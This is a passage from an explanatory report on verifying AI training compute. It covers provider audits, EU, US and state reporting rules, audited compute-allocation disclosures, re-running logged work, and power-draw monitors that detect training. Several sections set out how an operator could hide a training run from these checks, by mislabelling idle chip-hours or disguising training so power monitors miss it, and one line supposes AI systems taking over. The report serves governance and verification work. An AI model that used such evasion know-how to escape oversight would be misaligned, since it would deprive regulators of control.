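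A provider with thousands of customers also has to decide which ones to audit. The easiest way is to pick those that rented enough chips to cross a compute threshold, but the provider has to set the cut-off carefully. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP. But at a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, those chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough. A provider that used 60,000 chips as its cut-off would miss some customers who could have crossed the threshold.

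These audits should be fairly cheap, because they mostly use records that providers already keep. But Avellar and Grunewald list them as a new method that nobody has yet used to enforce export controls, and rate their likely effectiveness as medium. Heim and colleagues found that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating and billing chips. An outside auditor would have to learn each provider's system before trusting its totals.

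### Reports after an event and reports on a schedule

Avellar and Grunewald would have providers report each customer's total twice a year. Providers could instead report events as they happen, such as a training run passing a threshold. At 40% utilisation, job A passes 10^25 FLOP after about 12 days, so a prompt report would reach the verifier weeks before the run finished. If the run began on 1 January, a half-yearly report would arrive at least four months after the run ended.

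If no event report arrives, the verifier can't tell whether nobody crossed the threshold or a developer miscounted or chose not to report. A scheduled report is due even when there is nothing to declare, so the verifier notices if it is missing, and a company that wants to hide a run has to submit a false figure. Scheduled reports can also reveal customers whose compute use is just below a threshold or growing quickly.

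Regulators need reports triggered by specific events to intervene during a training run, and scheduled reports to establish that no run took place. Requiring both from the largest users would be sensible, since most of the work is in keeping the records.

### Comparing the provider's figures with the developer's

The developer knows much more than the provider about how it used compute, including the purpose of each job, which failed runs it restarted and how much compute it used elsewhere. But it also has more reason to present these facts favourably. Heim and colleagues suggest that the developer declare its compute use to the provider, which would check the declaration against its own records and pass on any inconsistency for investigation.

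This works best if the two figures come from different sources. A developer can estimate training compute without counting chips at all. For a standard language model, it is roughly

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training data

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 21 trillion tokens, would need about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer says that job A trained this model, the verifier can divide that figure by what job A's chips could have done at peak speed, which is 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP. The result is a utilisation of 40%, which is plausible for a large run.

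Now suppose the developer reports 42 trillion tokens and 10^26 FLOP for the same job. The developer's report and the provider's bill are each internally consistent, but together they imply a utilisation of 80%, which is implausibly high. Either one of the figures is wrong or some of the training took place on other chips. If the developer reports only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the implied utilisation is 16%. The run may have had technical problems, or the chips may also have been used for other work. In both cases, the verifier can use the comparison to decide which records to ask for, but can't determine from it what happened.

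The comparison would miss smaller errors. If the chips really ran at 50% and the developer understated its compute by two-fifths, the implied utilisation would be 30%, which wouldn't look unusual. The comparison is also less convincing when the provider has a stake in the developer's success. Heim and colleagues note that many leading AI companies either own their data centres or have close partnerships with a cloud company. If one company copied the other's figures, the match between their reports would not be evidence that the figures are correct.

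### Several providers, or none

A customer that uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP from each of three providers has used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but no single provider sees it pass 10^26. Someone has to add up the reports, which requires providers to use the same units and reporting periods and to recognise when customers with different names belong to the same parent company. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a shared platform like those that banks use to exchange signs of fraud.

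Heim and colleagues also propose that providers record how fast each customer uses compute. A developer that splits a training run between two providers may stay below the reporting threshold at both. But if it uses compute at a rate typical of a reportable run, either provider could notice and ask about it.

If a developer owns its chips instead of renting them, it produces the bill, the logs and the report on the training run itself, so the verifier has to compare them with outside evidence, such as a chip count or the electricity company's records. Heim and colleagues argue that reporting rules should also cover internal use, because otherwise a developer could avoid them by not calling itself a customer.

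### What developers must report

The EU has the most direct reporting duty. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. For job A, the deadline would be day 26 of the 60-day run at the latest, and probably earlier because the developer would have planned the run in advance.

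Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't make cloud companies report their customers' training runs, so the Commission initially has only the developer's own figure for training compute.

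California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. The threshold mainly determines which developers have safety duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Neither law requires regular reports of compute from developers or cloud companies. If a developer undercounted its compute and wrongly concluded that the law didn't apply to it, no routine report would reveal the mistake.

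The US federal government once planned a broader system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners to report clusters that had fast enough networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Cloud companies were to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. Heim and colleagues noted that American customers would still report only on themselves, and wanted cloud companies to keep records on them too.

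In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final, and the quarterly reports never began.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US export controls long had a gap that made customer checks especially important. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. BIS advised in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

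BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the site will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also applies if the data centre's customers have an ultimate parent based in one of these places, or if they get access through intermediaries. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved.

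BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of chip speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that separate data centres count together if they share resources and workloads as a single system. TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100s, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly less than the EU's threshold for a single model.

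This limit applies to capacity rather than work done. That makes it easier to check, because the provider only has to know which chips its customers can use and doesn't have to estimate utilisation. But the rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. To check whether a system qualifies for that exemption, someone would have to know what the chips were doing.

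The rule relies on suppliers to check the data centres, which must in turn check their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of these customer checks. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule more strictly, concluding that BIS would then presume the supplier knew of a violation.

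Data centres may struggle to supply the information because their customers may rent capacity on to others. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to know who those others are. Data centres that provided large amounts of compute to the restricted companies before the rule appeared also have little time, as they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions.

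The rule introduces some regular reports. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. Suppliers who use this exception must report to BIS every month, according to WilmerHale. These reports describe the products shipped, not how much compute each customer used. The rule also removed the data-centre validated end user programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This presumably ends the twice-yearly inventory reports that approved operators had to file.

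Governments that host the data centres could fill part of this gap. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A verifier could check the two figures against each other, since power use far above what the declared chips need could indicate undeclared chips.

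BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. It may also face a challenge to its legal authority. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly let it regulate remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. WilmerHale points out that BIS's support for the bill seemed to imply it needed the new power, and considers it unclear whether existing law allows everything in the rule.

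## Auditing what the compute was used for

A cloud company can see from its billing records that a developer used 64.8 million chip-hours in a quarter, but not whether the developer used them to train a new model, run safety tests or answer customers. The best evidence is in the developer's own job records, which the developer may have reason to falsify.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and let outside auditors check the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued that nearly every plan for pacing AI development depends on such disclosures. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out steps for companies to move compute away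 from work that makes AI systems more capable. The disclosures would let outsiders check that they had done so.

### From a running job to a published figure

Each company would first build a database of all the compute it uses, with an entry for every workload. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window, along with details that depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Who ran it | Other details in the log |
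|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key | Model, tokens and transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of a model | An internal access key | Model, tokens and transcript; links to any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | The job's owner | Model, tokens and transcript; a link to the workload it monitors |

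The links matter because an employee may start one AI agent that then launches fifty experiments. They also let an auditor compare entries. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, a job that serves a customer and a job that looks for misuse are both listed at 41 million tokens, as they should be if one is monitoring the other. The log has no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their data, so the auditor has less evidence of what their jobs were.

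The company then converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The ratio it chooses can noticeably change the result. Suppose a company serves customers with 100,000 H100s and does research on 40,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research uses 44% of the compute, but if each counts as three, it uses 55%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios.

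Next, the company uses both AI and human reviewers to classify each job. Capabilities work includes training better models, generating or filtering data for them, running experiments to improve algorithms, and using models internally for any of these purposes. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were spares, under repair or newly installed and not yet in use.

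Finally, the company would publish the share of compute that went to each category of work, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure would explain how the company and its auditor arrived at the figures, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work. The company would weight the sample by compute, so larger projects would be more likely to appear.

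Dean and Larsen give an example of a company's allocation before and after it moves compute away from capabilities work:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2% | 1% (inferred) |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
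| Total | 100% | 100% |

The shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%. The chart's caption in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the blog version of the same proposal, includes the 2% in the 19%, which would make the total 98%. The caption is probably wrong, because Larsen and Dean elsewhere give the capabilities total as 66%, which is 64% plus the 2%. In the second column, the five published shares add up to 99%, and the capabilities total of 20% is one point higher than capabilities R&D alone. The missing point is presumably customer output used for training.

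Actual figures on how developers use compute are scarce, but Anthropic had to publish some in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went on serving paying customers, up to 7% on free access to its models, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use.

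Those numbers look similar to the ones in the example, but they measure money rather than chip-hours, and the 66% includes safety research as well as capabilities work. The share for serving customers also depends on whether free users are counted, since including them could raise it from 27% to 34%. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

### What the auditor has to test

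Lifland gives the auditor two tasks. The first is to confirm that the declared compute, which the auditor can see, is allocated as the company claims. The second is to confirm that the company isn't using undeclared compute that the auditor can't see.

The auditor can draw jobs at random from the compute it can see, read their code, look at their datasets and interview the people who ran them. Outsiders can do some of this too, using the 30 published project descriptions. If capabilities projects account for a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If they account for 1%, the chance is only 26%. Someone also has to recognise the project as capabilities work from the company's own description.

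The auditor can look for missing compute by comparing the log with the number of chips. A company with a million H100-equivalents has 336 million chip-hours in a fortnight, and the jobs and idle time in the log have to add up to that. The auditor doesn't need to estimate utilisation, because an hour on a job counts as one chip-hour whether or not the chip was fully used.

However, the company can always make the total add up if it can label any unexplained hours as idle. If a company with a million H100-equivalents reports 7% idle time for the fortnight when the true figure is 5%, it has concealed 6.7 million chip-hours. That equals 20,000 chips running for the whole fortnight, which could do almost 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the chips were idle, such as repair tickets, installation dates and a list of spare chips by serial number. Power measurements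 would also help.

The company could also use another firm's chips, for example by paying that firm to generate training data. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies required to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customer data or any other data they retain from serving them. An auditor would have to check invoices and datasets to see whether a company kept to this, because its chip logs would not include the other firm's work.

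### How large the error could be

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A cap would put companies under considerable pressure to cheat, and they identify seven ways of attacking the process. In their diagram, five of these fall between the chips and the log. The other two, using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, fall between the log and the published figures. They say misclassification can happen without explicit deception. A team that wants its project to continue may persuade itself that the work is mainly about safety.

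Larsen and Dean argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. Their estimate comes from reasoning about a proposed process, not from trial audits. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail, so the 6% is best treated as a target to test in a trial.

An error of that size would still leave a lot of room for cheating. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it claims. In a fleet of a million H100-equivalents, six points is 60,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could complete the 10^26 FLOP example run in about 48 days. An audit with this much error could confirm a large shift, such as the fall from 66% to 20% in the example, but couldn't rule out one prohibited training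 run.

### Accounting for the chips' time

The AI Futures Project's auditors would check companies. Scher and Thiergart consider a harder case, in which governments check each other and a well-resourced state may try to cheat. Compute accounting is one of their methods for establishing that a known data centre isn't being used for a large training run.

Each data centre would keep a registry of what its chips did. The verifier would test the entries to see whether the unverified chip time was too short for a prohibited run. A verifier also has to combine results from different sites, because developers are getting better at spreading one run across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest that sites with around 5,000 chips might be able to train a large model together.

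A developer might also split one run into many jobs so that each looks too small to matter. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist say they think this can probably be detected. They base their approach on what cloud providers could realistically observe, so it may not work as well against a government that runs its own data centres.

Compute accounting is complicated because chips repeat some calculations, so not every FLOP they perform contributes directly to the finished model. To save memory, a developer may have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can increase the work in a standard training step by up to a third. After a fault, the chips must also redo whatever they had done since the last saved copy of the model.

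A developer that estimates its training compute from the size of the model and its data leaves out calculations that the chips repeat. Suppose it declares a run of 10^25 FLOP. Recalculating intermediate results raises the chips' work to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, and redoing an eighth of that after faults raises it to 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration is honest, but the run occupied the chips for 50% longer than the declared figure suggests.

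Now suppose that a cluster of 10,000 H100s did 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, including repetitions, which would take it about 87 days at 40% utilisation. The developer declares two runs of 10^25 FLOP each. With 50% extra work, these account for everything the chips did. Without any repetitions, they account for only two-thirds of it, which leaves enough for a third run of the same size. How much the verifier can rule out depends on how precisely it knows the extra work:

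| Extra work from repeated calculations | Work the two runs required (FLOP) | Most that could be unaccounted for (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0% to 50% | 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 40% to 50% | 2.8 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 48% to 50% | 2.96 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 |

In the first row, the verifier can't rule out an undeclared run large enough for the EU to presume that the model poses systemic risk. In the last row, it can rule out any run larger than about GPT-3's. The uncertainty also grows with the amount of compute, so if a cluster did 100 times as much work, the verifier in the first row could miss a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP. The verifier has to measure the repetitions. Asking the developer for a more precise total doesn't help much, because the developer could overstate the repetitions to cover other work.

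### Re-running a sample

The most direct approach is to re-run randomly chosen segments of the work from the developer's saved copies, as in the proof-of-learning method that Shavit started from. The verifier would also time the segments to see how much chip time each one needed. Small numerical differences between runs are normal, so the test has to allow for them without letting a false entry pass.

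If 6% of the logged chip time is false, and the verifier recognises every false segment it tests, re-running 49 random segments gives it a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If each segment takes 1,000 chips one hour to re-run, the test uses 49,000 chip-hours, less than 0.02% of what a fleet of a million H100-equivalents can do in a fortnight. If only 1% of the chip time is false, the verifier would have to re-run 299 segments for the same chance, using less than 0.1% of the fleet's capacity over that fortnight.

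It is difficult to decide where to do the audit. The developer won't want its code and weights in the verifier's data centre, and the verifier has little reason to trust the developer's. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, but call this "a tall order". Much of its hardware and software would need inspection, and if the two sides were rival states, both would have to be satisfied with it.

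*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design meant to reduce the need for trust. Several machines repeat the same calculation, the system compares their answers, and physical monitoring protects the equipment. Both sides need to trust only some simple analogue parts, which people can inspect. The verifier receives only a disclosure in an agreed format.

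MIRI's design would replace this re-running with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. These proofs let a developer show that a calculation was correct without revealing the model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and outside collaborators have built a prototype, FlashProve, that proves a specific model produced a specific reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prototype needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

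Producing proofs currently takes far too much compute for routine auditing. If a company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers, re-running 1% of that work takes about 0.2% of its total compute, while producing proofs for the same sample would take almost 14%. Anthropic warns that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the code may not match exactly.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned demonstrator with 16 H100s that would log each job with a manifest and a signed receipt. Hashes would link the receipts so that nobody could alter or remove an old one without detection. The company plans to invite attacks on the system and publish the results, including failures, which would provide some evidence of how well such records resist falsification.

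### The line between capabilities and safety research

Re-running a job can establish exactly what the chips calculated, but not why the developer ran it. Suppose a company develops a training method that makes its model follow instructions more reliably. The model may become safer, because it is less likely to do something its user didn't want, but it also becomes a better product and perhaps a better research assistant. Reasonable auditors could disagree about whether to count this work as safety research.

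Dean and Larsen resolve such cases by counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they can't define the category precisely, but argue that the exact line doesn't matter as long as a company can't use its "non-capabilities" compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. Counting mixed work this way makes the rule harder to exploit, but it also means that a cap would restrict some useful safety research. The auditor still has to judge how much an experiment might help the next model.

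In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested avoiding most of this classification. It thought a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, partly because the company knows far more about its own work and partly because most projects would mix the two. Under its proposal, companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the results and code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost while its competitors shared the benefit.

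An auditor can check whether a company published its work much more easily than judge why the company did it. But if researchers had to publish the details, they might avoid using the company's best models and code, which could make their work less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors for others. It would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, which would be tolerable even if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the system worked.

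Fist and Khan's think tank, the Institute for Progress, has a plan to shift resources past a danger threshold, which starts by specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. An auditor would then have fewer kinds of work to identify, but people would first have to agree on the list, and new research methods could quickly make it outdated.

Companies already decide for themselves what counts as safety work. Anthropic bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, but exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). To check compliance, an outside auditor would have to decide whether it agreed with Anthropic about what safety work is. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research from its own version of such a rule too, but would drop the exemption if it made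 the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

### Is a cap on a category easier to check?

A cap on capabilities compute is harder to check than a limit on the number of chips, because inspectors must count the chips and then also audit what they were used for.

To check a limit on the size of a training run, the verifier has to estimate utilisation and decide which jobs contributed to the same model. A cap on the share of chip-hours spent on capabilities requires neither, but the verifier does have to separate capabilities work from everything else. Which rule is easier to check depends on whether the operator's records show more clearly how heavily the chips were used or what they were used for.

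A requirement to use a minimum share of compute for serving customers may be the most practical to check, because people outside the company can confirm it. Customers have bills, and their payments should roughly match the compute the company says it used for them. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a minimum of 70%. The simplest version of the rule is 100%, which would amount to a pause in development, since companies would have to leave any other compute idle. An auditor would then not need to distinguish safety from capabilities research, but would still have to look for customers who were really working for the company.

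A cap on a share of compute also lets the total amount grow, which a fixed cap would not. If a company doubles its fleet, 15% of its compute is twice as much as before. A company that raises its utilisation from 40% to 50% gets a quarter more work out of the same chip-hours. A regulator that wanted to hold the amount of research constant would have to lower the percentage as fleets grew and software improved.

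Lifland nevertheless prefers a cap on AI research compute to a rule that only delays training runs. While a company waited to train, its researchers could keep improving their algorithms. This would create what he calls a "software overhang", and the next approved run might bring a sudden jump in capabilities. Rivals could also steal the improvements before that run. He therefore accepts the difficulty of classifying research, though his argument doesn't make the classification more reliable.

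### Objections to the disclosures

Companies may object that the figures would help their competitors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic described information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive when it gave employee-like access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It preferred to let evaluators see this information privately and publish their conclusions. The METR researchers' access excludes customer data and details of model architecture, though, and an auditor of compute logs might need some of both. Lifland says public disclosure is desirable but less necessary than the audit itself, so a company could keep the figures confidential if an independent auditor checked them.

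Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could also lie, and that a group of employees might conceal a project even from the company's leaders. They want companies to include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then move the disclosures as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect chief executives and boards facing such liability to check the figures carefully themselves. They also want companies to state explicitly that they haven't used outside compute or misclassified capabilities work, so that a false statement would be harder to excuse as an oversight.

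The first step may not accomplish much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps another "for real". He is discussing risk reports, which he thinks any of the large companies could game. A compute disclosure contains more numbers, so it is easier to contradict, but the company still chooses how to describe its projects.

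Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, and they want to avoid creating a regulatory system that governments or others could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Lifland doesn't answer this directly, but he argues that even a rule that applies only when AI becomes dangerous needs verified allocations. Otherwise, a company told to stop could continue on unmonitored chips. A regulator could therefore require the disclosures now and decide later whether to impose a cap.

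Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think even a successful limit would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the extra year to establish something more durable.

### One audit of the logs, or one every fortnight

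If a company keeps complete, tamper-evident logs, one audit at the end of the year can establish how much compute went into capabilities work over all 26 fortnights. This might be enough for a company that wants to prove it kept a promise.

An auditor who sees the records of only one randomly chosen fortnight in a year has a less than 4% chance of choosing the one in which a two-week violation took place. The choice also matters for honest companies, since a company that finished a large training run last week will look very different from one that is about to begin a run. The AI Futures Project warns that a company expecting a pause might generate training data beforehand for later use. An audit that began on the first day of the pause would miss this.

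A company that reports every fortnight has to commit to its figures before it knows which later evidence might contradict them. It also has less time to invent a convincing history, and the auditor can question employees while they still remember the work. If the compute reported for capabilities research suddenly falls just as the compute reported as idle rises, the auditor can inspect the supposedly idle chips within weeks.

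Frequent reports also make it possible to enforce a cap more evenly. A 15% cap averaged over a year would let a company devote its entire fleet to capabilities work for almost 55 days if it did none for the rest of the year. Applying the cap to each fortnight would prevent the company from saving up its allowance.

Averaging more reports reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If each fortnight's figure were wrong by about six points in a random direction, the average over a year would be wrong by only about 1.2 points. But if the company labels the same capabilities project as safety research every time, the error will be as large after 26 reports as after one. The auditor would therefore do better to spend some of its time investigating one large project thoroughly than to check the same label every two weeks.

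The series of reports becomes more useful when the company releases a new model. If outsiders estimate that training the model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the previous months' reports should include that compute. If they don't, the company must have used chips outside the log, recorded the training as something else or found a way to train the model with much less compute. The auditor can then ask for the records that would show which of these happened.

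## Measuring workloads between visits

A verifier's own instruments can run continuously between visits, and their readings don't depend on the operator's logs. Researchers have studied three main options: measuring the electricity that chips use, recording the data that crosses a cluster's boundary, and having each chip sign reports on its own work.

### What a current probe can detect

During training, chips repeatedly calculate how to adjust the model and exchange their results, about once a second in a large run. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the current rises and falls in a regular pattern. The pattern is less regular during inference, because requests arrive at different times and the chips process them in constantly changing groups. A probe on a power cable can detect this difference without giving the verifier access to code or data.

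One way to use the signal is to train a classifier on examples of each kind of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, collected 1,610 five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that their classifier recognised training with 97% accuracy on families of models that weren't in its examples. Against one kind of disguised training, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but a second test raised it to at least 98%. The verifier has to anticipate each disguise, and the classifier has to work on chips other than those it was trained on.

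In November 2026, Kimpson tested an alternative that needs no examples of prohibited work. The verifier records the chip's signals while it runs all the permitted workloads, and later flags any signal that looks different.

Kimpson attached a current probe to one supply line of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity at about 200,000 readings per second. The AI workloads all used a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating replies and idling. The prohibited work was training, done either openly or disguised in one of five ways, such as mixing it with inference.

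Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of the signal's shape in each. A statistical model fitted only to recordings of permitted work scored how unusual each window was. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a separate set of recordings of permitted work would exceed it. For continuous monitoring, an alarm began only when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

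| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows of disguised training flagged | At least 99.9% |
| Windows of reply generation wrongly flagged | 0.6% |
| Windows of idling wrongly flagged | 0.1% |
| Training episodes of 5 to 240 seconds hidden within inference | All 188 detected, with a median delay of 3 seconds |
| Alarms in 8.8 hours of permitted work | 1 |

The false-alarm rate is the least certain of these results. Less than half an hour of the permitted work in the monitoring test was inference, and the rest was idling. The inference triggered no false alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour.

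Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large cluster. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor with that false alarm rate, the verifier would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier could choose to investigate only when hundreds of chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run would affect many at once. But a harmless software update might also trigger alarms on many chips at once.

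An alarm also means only that the work doesn't resemble the recordings. Ordinary non-AI computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, so the operator would have to declare all its work in advance and let inspectors record it. If they forgot one permitted kind, the monitor might sound almost constantly whenever the chip did that work, which would be a nuisance but would alert them to the omission.

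It is much worse if the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording permitted work, because the monitor may then classify training as normal and fail to flag it later. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and occasionally run known training to test the monitor. The test has to resemble the disguised training that concerns inspectors, because one faulty monitor still detected ordinary training but missed a disguised run. The recordings should also span several days. In a rough check, short recordings from a single day led to false flags on 29% of reply generation on other days.

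### From one chip to a data centre

The H200 result shows that the method can work on one chip running one small model. A frontier model with 400 billion weights would be about 2,400 times larger, and training it would involve thousands of chips. A company serving many models would need many more reference recordings. Kimpson didn't test how scale or the number of models would affect accuracy, or whether one probe could monitor several chips.

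A meter on the supply to a whole building would be easier to install than 100,000 probes, but it would measure all the workloads together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this arrangement in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. A training run's regular cycle should produce a peak at one frequency in the building's power use, but the frequency drifts because a slow chip can delay all the others and heat or network congestion can change the training speed. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

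If the operator made no attempt to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. The researchers then tested eight ways of hiding the pattern, and one worked fairly well. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day.

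In small training experiments, an operator hiding the workload also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for the 29-day example run, it would take 56 to 106 days on the same chips. The verifier would have more time to detect the run, and the operator would gain less from hiding it.

The false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1%, which would mean about one false alarm every ten days for a verifier monitoring 100 sites. But this rate comes from simulated data, and the researchers chose how much the inference load fluctuated. Other workloads with a regular cycle also trigger the detector. In most of the tests, the researchers assumed that the power signal reached the meter unchanged, but power supplies and batteries in a real building might smooth it out.

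### How much work the electricity can account for

A meter may show that a cluster is training a model but give little indication of how much compute it is using. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers calculated how much extra work an operator could do without using more electricity than its declared work might plausibly need.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them and the voltage it runs at. The same energy reading can therefore be consistent with very different amounts of work. As a share of what the chips could do at peak speed, the hidden work that the energy reading allows is at most

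h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × C)

Here *h* is the share of capacity used by declared work, and *r_high* and *r_low* are the highest and lowest plausible amounts of energy a declared operation uses. *r_hidden* is the least energy a hidden operation uses. The second term covers uncertainty about the energy used for other purposes, such as cooling. *ΔE* is the size of that uncertainty, and *C* is the chips' total capacity. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, which sometimes lowers the limit further.

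Suppose declared work takes up 40% of capacity and each declared operation uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, while a hidden one uses at least 1. Ignoring the second term, hidden work could take up to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of capacity. If the verifier re-runs some declared work and finds that each operation uses between 1 and 1.05 units, the limit drops to 2%.

The researchers measured these overheads on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. The last column of the table applies their results to the example cluster, assuming its newer chips behave the same way.

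| Case | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | Example cluster over 29 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reading only, worst case | Up to 116% | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Energy reading only, operator matches the energy use of honest work | At least 41% | 1.0 × 10^26 |
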